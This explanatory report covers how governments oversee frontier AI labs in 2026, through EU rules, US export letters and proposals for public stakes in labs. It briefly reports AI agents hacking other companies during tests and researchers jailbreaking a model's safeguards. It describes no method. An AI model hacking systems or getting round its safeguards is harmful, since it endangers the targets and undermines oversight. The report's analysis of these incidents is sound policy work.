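So far the AI Office has moved cautiously. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these don't resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In October 2026, it was reported to be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to the hacking, and some argued that its research exemption covered the tests in which the hacking happened (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human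 direction'*). In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, but formal investigations could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

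### What the United States did in mid-2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed out that it created a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

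The frontier-model section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but the order leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws unchanged. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A White House official later described the order as barring any mandatory licensing of AI models, which is broader than its text.

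The Commerce Department used one of those other laws ten days later. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

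This order was binding, but its legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown found in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In three earlier opinions, still on its website, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

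No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic had its models back by 1 July, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. If the case had continued, Legion would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency.

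OpenAI never received such a letter. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stage the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and allow only about 20 at launch (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and argued that it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

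The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited talks with the administration for "many changes". When reporters said the government had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

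The official was right about the law, since nothing legally obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models. According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also phoned Altman to warn against a release without approval. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that labs now knew his bureau had "tools" it could use if they didn't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

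### Who could stop a model that failed a safety test?

Suppose a lab's new model fails a safety test because testers get past its safeguards and use it to break into a simulated hospital network. The lab plans to release the model in two weeks anyway, since a rival has just brought out a better one.

A European regulator should already know that the model exists, because the lab had to notify the Commission while developing it. The AI Office can demand the test results, ask for access and request that the lab hold the model back. But two weeks is very little time, because the office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model and must give the lab a deadline for providing access. The Act doesn't make labs wait for approval, so this one could release the model in the meantime and risk a fine or a recall. It could also release the model everywhere except Europe.

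The June order gives no agency the power to block a release, so a US regulator would have to find another way to do it. Commerce could send another export letter, and it would have a plausible national security reason if the model helps people attack hospitals. If the model had instead failed a test of how it responds to suicidal users, export law would be a poor fit.

A passive holder of 5% of the shares might not hear about the failed test. It could write to the board, vote against directors at the next annual meeting or sell its shares, but none of this would stop a release in two weeks. The Fable case may be a real example. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, though its preferred shares carry no votes, and its researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive took concerns about the safeguards to the White House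 before Commerce acted. Kessler wouldn't confirm this and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". If the report is right, a major shareholder thought the government could do more about the problem than it could do itself as a shareholder.

A majority owner has far more power, provided its shares carry most of the votes. It could replace the board, and the new directors could order the managers to cancel the release worldwide. This might take anywhere from a day to several weeks, depending on the company's rules. The other shareholders could sue if they thought the government was sacrificing their profits, but such a suit would be harder to win at Anthropic and OpenAI because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit. Control would also be very expensive. Half of Anthropic was worth $750 billion at its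 offer price, and because the company has special classes of shares, even buying half might not give the government control.

If a golden share's veto covered models that fail an agreed test, the government could stop the release at once without buying the company or persuading other shareholders. A veto that covered only foreign takeovers and a move of the headquarters couldn't stop it. The terms would also have to give the government a right to see test results, so that it would know when a model had failed.

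A guarantor could act if its contract made such a release a breach of covenant. Declaring a default could cost it a lot of money, but if it had agreed to guarantee the loan in instalments, it could threaten to withhold the next one instead. Suppose it has guaranteed $4 billion of a planned $10 billion, and the next $2 billion needs its approval. Refusing would cost it nothing, and the lab would have to borrow that $2 billion at 10% instead of 5%, which would cost an extra $100 million a year. A successful new model could easily earn more than that, so the lab might release it anyway. The threat would be much stronger if no private lender would lend the money without a guarantee. A covenant would therefore probably restrain OpenAI more than Anthropic, which has less need of new funding.

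In this example, a well-drafted golden share would be the quickest way to stop the release. But it would bind only one lab, and the rival could still release an equally dangerous model. Only the regulator could make both labs meet the same standard. All of these powers depend on the government being willing to use them, and a government that would profit from the release may be less willing.

### When a deal takes the place of a rule

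Anthropic regained access to its models by promising to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick listed these promises in the letter that lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

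Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains a longer list of commitments. The company would give officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas that matter to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also promptly report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing capacity for government research. A regulator might well demand some of these things from every lab. Here they applied to one company as a condition of getting its product back, and the government had not bought shares in the company or lent it money.

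The AI Act provides for this kind of bargain. If a lab in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and close the matter. The terms can be as specific to one company as Anthropic's were. But the Commission can set them only for a purpose the Act names, and the lab can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

A government can also use its power to grant licences to raise money. The chip makers AMD and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The payment wouldn't make the chips safer if they were too dangerous to sell to China, and the government had little reason to withhold the licences if they weren't. One could argue that most security risks fall between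 these two cases and that the money compensates the public for a small risk. Even so, a licensing office that brings in revenue has a motive to approve sales it would otherwise refuse.

The main advantage of making rules by bargain is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, whereas the EU was still deciding in December whether to open formal investigations into hacking that the companies had disclosed over the summer. A deal can also fit the problem closely. Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests to the model, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A legislature would struggle to write a rule that specific in under three weeks. However, the filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

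Unequal treatment is the most obvious drawback. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found. Commerce restricted none of them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and there was a case for treating its model differently. Without its safeguards, Fable's underlying system was better at cyberattacks than any other model, so a hole in those safeguards could matter more than a similar hole in a weaker product. But Commerce didn't make that argument in its letter to Anthropic, which gave no specific details of the security concern.

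Review was also weak. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to sign off on the letter, whereas several would have signed off on an ordinary licence application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply to everyone. The 26 June letter that partly lifted the controls mentioned Anthropic's commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A lab in this position has little incentive to go to court, because it will need the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model.

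An emergency order to one company is easiest to defend for the first few days, while officials work out how serious a danger is. Its weaknesses matter more the longer it lasts. The disagreement over Fable was largely about whether the bypass revealed any capability that other models lacked, and a published test for all labs could have answered that much sooner. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a process set out in statute that applied equally to every frontier developer.

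Such deals also make it harder to judge a government stake on its merits. Six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, news broke that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025, so it wasn't simply a response to the delay. But when officials are deciding who may use a company's newest product, neither the company nor the government can easily prove that a gift of shares didn't influence the decision.

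## Who has proposed public stakes in AI labs, and could the US government lawfully take them?

Proposals for public stakes in American AI labs have come from the labs, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump. They range from a gift of 1% of one company to a law that would transfer half of every large AI business to the Treasury. By early December 2026, none had given the federal government a share in a frontier lab.

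OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a paper published on 6 April 2026 (The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects on AI and economic opportunity (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Neither the paper nor the grants committed OpenAI to giving up any of its own shares.

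In June, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with AI executives, including Sam Altman, about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government. The returns might go to all American households as dividends. The next day, Trump confirmed that he had spoken to "all of them" about making the public a partner, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

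In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to the government. The two sides hadn't agreed on final terms (Free Press Journal). The Fulcrum valued a 5% stake at $42.6 billion, which implies a company valuation of $852 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is now seeking from investors, the same stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Altman wanted other AI companies to make similar gifts.

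### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June, Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced a U.S. Senate bill that would make public stakes compulsory. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create an "excise tax" that companies pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The tax would apply separately to each class of share, so a company couldn't give the Treasury only non-voting shares.

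The tax would cover any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. The bill counts data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as AI businesses, so the tax would reach Nvidia and the large cloud companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate Google DeepMind from its search engine. The bill would also bar any company in another line of business from continuing to "hold" the AI company, which might force Amazon to sell its shares in Anthropic.

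A company would owe this tax again whenever it issued more shares, even to pay its staff, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a lab is worth $90 billion after paying the initial tax, with private shareholders and the Treasury each owning $45 billion of it. The lab then sells $10 billion of new shares to investors, which raises its value to $100 billion, and gives the Treasury the same number of shares for free. The Treasury now holds $50 billion and the new investors $10 billion, so the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $45 billion to $40 billion. This would give the lab a strong reason to borrow instead, and the debt would make it more likely to fail in a slump.

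A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to restrict such dismissals. The commission might therefore be less independent of the White House than Sanders intends.

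Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, and that an annual payout of 5% would come to more than $1,000 per person. That payout would total $350 billion a year, and the bill doesn't explain where the cash would come from. It lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but no payout may require a sale of shares. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so unless the commission made them start or chose to sell shares, Congress would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

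The bill also bars the fund from rescuing insolvent companies. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but the public's payouts would still shrink. The bill cites Alaska's oil-funded dividend, which fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

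### Shares that companies give away themselves

On 18 October, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base level. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) instead reports that the increases were tied to revenue targets. Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

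Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026), which were worth $70 billion at the offer price. The fund is closer to a corporate charity than to a government stake. Anthropic wholly owns it (Slashdot, *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares*, 2026), the public has no legal claim on it, and other shareholders give up value only when the fund sells shares or gives them away.

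Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give its shares directly to the public, then pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) reported in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* that Anthropic didn't say whether it would do the same. Because SpaceX owns xAI, Musk's plan would give children a small interest in a frontier lab, but it would give the government no stake.

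### Trump on OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

In an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chip maker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." OpenAI had reportedly made its offer by then, while Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

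Trump has also mused publicly about a government stake in Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. The news site Semafor reported on 1 December that senior White House officials said those comments "should be taken seriously". In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) expected close scrutiny of such a deal in Congress, where members of both parties are frustrated with Nvidia's chief executive and the White House.

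| Proposal | Size | Votes | Who would hold the shares | Compulsory? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left open | Left open | A public fund | No | Discussion paper |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Yes, with board seats | A Treasury fund run by a commission | Yes | Unlikely to pass |
| White House talks with labs | No agreed figure | Undecided | The government, for the public's benefit | No | No deal |
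| OpenAI's reported offer | 1% to 5% | Undecided | The government, perhaps through a wealth fund | No | No final terms |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, possibly rising | None | Anthropic itself | No | Shares set aside |
| Musk's SpaceX pledge | Unclear | Unclear | American children | No | Pledge |
| Stake in Nvidia | No figure | Undecided | The government | Unclear | Idea under discussion |

### What 5% would mean for a household

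The United States has roughly 135 million households. The table divides each holding equally among them and assumes a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill.

| Holding | Total value | Value per household | Yearly payout per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852bn | $42.6bn | $316 | $16 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25tn | $62.5bn | $463 | $23 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.5tn | $75bn | $556 | $28 |
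| 5% of OpenAI and other large AI companies | $800bn | $5,900 | $300 |
| 50% of AI companies under Sanders's bill | $7tn | $51,900 | $2,600 |

The Fulcrum estimates that the government would receive $800 billion if companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all matched OpenAI's gift. Most of that would come from companies that have not offered anything.

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation than the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, even though the shares had risen. The two figures probably count different numbers of shares. At $1.3 trillion, a 5% stake would pay $24 per household each year instead of $28.

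A stake in one lab would therefore do little for household incomes at today's prices. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable as it now hopes to be, a 5% stake would pay about $230 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that such a fund is either based on hype or far too small to make up for the damage AI does. These figures support the objection about size, at least for a gift from OpenAI alone.

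### Reactions to the proposals

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, blamed the labs' chief executives for frightening people with predictions of mass job losses, and wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". But he opposed public ownership because he feared a "central government AI" that could watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* attributed his position mainly to his libertarian views and to worry about what Democrats might do with the shares. His objection is strongest against a stake with board seats, because a 5% holding without votes would give officials no direct means of changing what a model says.

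Even a small stake would give officials a financial interest in decisions about whether to hold back an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. One who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favour. But the idea predated the government's limits on GPT-5.6.

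The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized Sanders's bill, pointing out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned, whereas Sanders would force private companies to give up shares. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on books, journalism and computer code that the public created (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, 2026). But most recent books and code belong to particular authors, not to the public, and those authors have the stronger claim to compensation if a lab used their work unlawfully. Sanders's argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody owns, though that knowledge also helped build many industries he doesn't propose to tax this way.

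Policy analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. The bill partly addresses this by generally continuing to treat a lab as American for tax purposes if it moved its headquarters overseas while its old shareholders still owned most of it, but founders could still start their next company in another country. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objected that the bill would also create a new regulatory regime for the industry.

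### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI?

A public stake in Anthropic would bring less influence than its size suggests. The company has five classes of ordinary share. Investors on the stock market buy Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the votes. Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, normally carry no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters but give them no part of the company's value.

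The holders of two shares control most decisions at Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. Neither share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's value. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

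If the government owned 5% of the Class A shares, it would have about 2.5% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. Class N shares would give it no votes. Sanders's bill would give the Treasury exactly 50% of the votes by also making Anthropic issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The Treasury would then have half of the founders' 50.1% and half of the other 49.9%. It could block anything that needed a majority but couldn't pass anything alone. If a company underpaid the tax, a penalty would raise the Treasury's holding to 60%, which would normally be enough for control.

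At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the shares but can appoint the whole board. A gift of 5% of the shares wouldn't affect that power. Under Sanders's bill, the Treasury's influence over OpenAI's board would depend on whether the foundation's power comes from a class of shares that the company would have to duplicate.

### What could the president do without Congress?

The government acquired its Intel stake with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor development and manufacturing. Intel was already due to receive grants, and the administration demanded shares in return. The same approach can't easily work for an AI lab, because the Act pays for chips and chip-making equipment, not for training models, and the labs have no comparable grants that officials could turn into shares. Even for Intel the legal basis is debatable, because the Act doesn't expressly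 authorise buying shares. Axios concluded that a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress.

Nvidia fits the subject of the CHIPS Act better, but it doesn't need a subsidy. The administration can pressure it mainly by controlling exports of its chips. Demanding shares in exchange for export licences would face legal obstacles from the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids fees for licence applications, and from the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Shares that Nvidia offered voluntarily would raise fewer problems, though a court might question whether the offer was truly voluntary.

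The Defense Production Act of 1950, a temporary law that Congress has repeatedly renewed, gives the president several powers over private industry. Under Title I, the president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before others. A lab might have to sell computing capacity to the armed forces, for example, but it wouldn't have to give up any shares.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president use loans, guarantees and purchases to support production that national defence needs. The Pentagon has used it to buy shares in the rare-earth producer MP Materials, which officials could cite as a precedent for buying shares in an AI lab. But the president must normally find that American industry can't reasonably be expected to meet the need in time without help. That would be hard to argue for Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion from investors in November.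 The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency, but he would still need money from Congress, and 5% of Anthropic would cost $75 billion at the offer price.

A gift of shares would spare the government the cost of buying them, but existing law limits what it can do with them. The Treasury can accept donated shares under a law meant to reduce the public debt, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds for that purpose. The Commerce Department has a broader power to accept gifts that help its own work, though paying dividends to every household would be hard to describe that way. Officials could perhaps hold OpenAI's shares for a time. They would need a new law to keep the shares in a permanent wealth fund and distribute the returns, because the Constitution requires Congress to approve any payment from the Treasury.

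One idea is to put the shares into "Trump accounts", the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. That would probably need legislation too, because until a child is nearly 18, the law limits these accounts to low-fee funds that track a broad index of American companies, so they can't hold OpenAI shares directly.

These limits matter only if someone enforces them. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, the government took almost 80% of its shares. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal authority to demand them, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the shareholders' claim two years later, ruling that only AIG had the right to sue.

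Intel's experience suggests that companies may also be afraid to resist. According to board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences", Primack reported. But a lab that goes to court can win. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

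### Is a tax paid in shares a tax or a taking?

Congress could pass Sanders's bill, but companies would challenge it under the Fifth Amendment. The amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Taxes don't count as takings and require no compensation, so the case would depend on whether the courts accepted that the bill imposed a tax. Courts look at what a law does as well as what Congress calls it.

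A 2015 Supreme Court case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, would help the companies. To support raisin prices, the department had required growers to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year. The court ruled that this was a taking and that the growers were owed compensation. A demand for half of a company's shares looks similar, since the government would be demanding a particular kind of property rather than money.

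The government would have two main replies. The first is that the raisin programme regulated a market and didn't claim to be a tax, while Sanders's bill would amend the tax code. The second is that the bill wouldn't take existing shares, because the company would issue new ones. This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because a shareholder who owned 2% of a company before the tax would own 1% afterwards and get nothing in return, while the lost value would go to the Treasury.

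Even if the courts accepted that it was a tax, the bill might fail because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. The Supreme Court has treated taxes on owning property as direct. Residents of a state with 10% of the population must pay 10% of such a tax, which would be unworkable when the largest labs are concentrated in California.

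Sanders's bill tries to avoid this by taxing "AI activity". That approach has some support in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.*, a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. But Congress based that tax on a company's income. Under Sanders's bill, a company would owe half of its shares whether its AI business had sales of $201 million or $100 billion, which makes the tax look more like one on ownership than on activity.

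The companies would have a strong case, though no court has decided one quite like it. If they won on the Takings Clause, the government would have to pay for what it took or give it back. Half of Anthropic would cost about $750 billion. Congress could reduce the legal risk by charging a cash tax on AI profits and letting companies pay it in shares instead. A company short of cash might choose shares, but a profitable one could pay in cash and avoid having the government on its board.

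### Could the president seize a lab?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman issued an executive order directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take control of most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared a shortage of weapons. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president had no power to do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

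Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labour disputes and decided against it.

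A president who seized an AI lab today would probably be in a similar position to Truman. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition certain property for national defence, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The general law on compulsory purchase covers land, not shares. A real emergency might make judges more cautious about intervening, but the Supreme Court struck down Truman's order during the Korean War.

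If Congress authorised a seizure, the Takings Clause would require the government to pay. Buying all of Anthropic at the offer price would cost $1.5 trillion. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the government might gain control for far less by taking only the Class F and Class T shares. Both now exist, since Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share just before it completed its listing in November.

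Porcaro starts with a simple company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing every share would cost the government $200 million, while seizing 51% would cost $102 million and still give it control. At Anthropic, votes and economic value are almost completely separate. Whoever held the Class F and Class T shares could choose every director but would have no right to the company's profits through those shares. A court would probably assign some value to control, but Porcaro thinks it could be far below the value of the whole company.

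Compensation law offers some support for this. Courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The trust isn't supposed to profit from its share, so its financial loss might be close to nothing. The founders would have a better claim, because buyers often pay extra for control of a company. If a court valued control at 2% of Anthropic, the government would owe $30 billion.

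The other shareholders would also demand compensation if the seizure caused the stock to fall. A 30% drop from the offer price would cost them $450 billion. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic doesn't have to maximise profits, and its prospectus warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. The shareholders would still own their shares, and a fall in value is usually not enough to prove a taking. But they bought into a company controlled by its founders and an independent trust, and a judge might not accept that the prospectus warning covered a government takeover. Porcaro expects courts to be sceptical of such a novel approach.

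Anthropic's rules could make a seizure less effective. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If that rule still applied after a seizure, the founders could resign and leave the government without the share's votes. The Class T share has no such condition and would still let the government elect most of the board, so it is probably the more valuable of the two for lasting control.

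The government also couldn't seize the staff. Engineers who objected could leave for a rival or start a new lab, and the seized models would soon fall behind those of competitors. A seizure might still work if the government only wanted to shut down a dangerous project, but it would work much less well for keeping a leading lab running.

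## Which AI developers already have governments as shareholders?

Several foreign governments own shares in frontier AI labs, but the US government owns none. State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Oman and Singapore have bought shares in American labs, as has a company backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund. France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China have invested in domestic developers, which they also regulate.

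### Gulf money in American labs

MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

An MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on its Anthropic shares at about $20 billion at the close of trading on 19 November, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). At $97.17 a share, MGX would need about 206 million shares to make that gain even if it had paid nothing for them, so it owns at least 1% of the company. The stock closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), reducing the gain by at least $1.7 billion. Abu Dhabi may not keep all of the profit. MGX's first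 fund raised $49 billion, and Reddy reports that its investors came from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf.

MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a state fund with about $524 billion, has invested in three consecutive Anthropic funding rounds. The first, in September 2025, valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and the company named QIA as a "significant" investor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern state funds as a source of money that Anthropic had previously ignored. But a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, already held Anthropic shares, having bought about $500 million of them in 2024 from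 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

QIA (2026) announced its latest purchase in May without giving the amount. The same statement lists GIC, one of Singapore's state investment companies, among the co-leaders of the round. GIC also co-led the previous round with the investment firm Coatue.

The Qatari and Omani state funds invested in xAI in December 2024. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in early 2026 and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. At the valuations reported at the time, $3 billion was equivalent to about 1.3% of xAI but only about 0.25% of the combined company.

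### What the Gulf funds wanted and what they got

These funds invest partly for the returns. QIA describes itself as a long-term investor that provides "patient capital". Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) reported that QIA's AI holdings count towards a promise to invest $500 billion in the United States, so they also have a diplomatic purpose.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also want computing capacity at home. In 2025, OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt one in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The two states, or companies close to them, had already invested in the labs or were doing so when these deals were made, but that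 doesn't prove that the shares secured the deals. The Gulf also offers cheap energy, land and governments eager to buy AI services, which would attract labs anyway.

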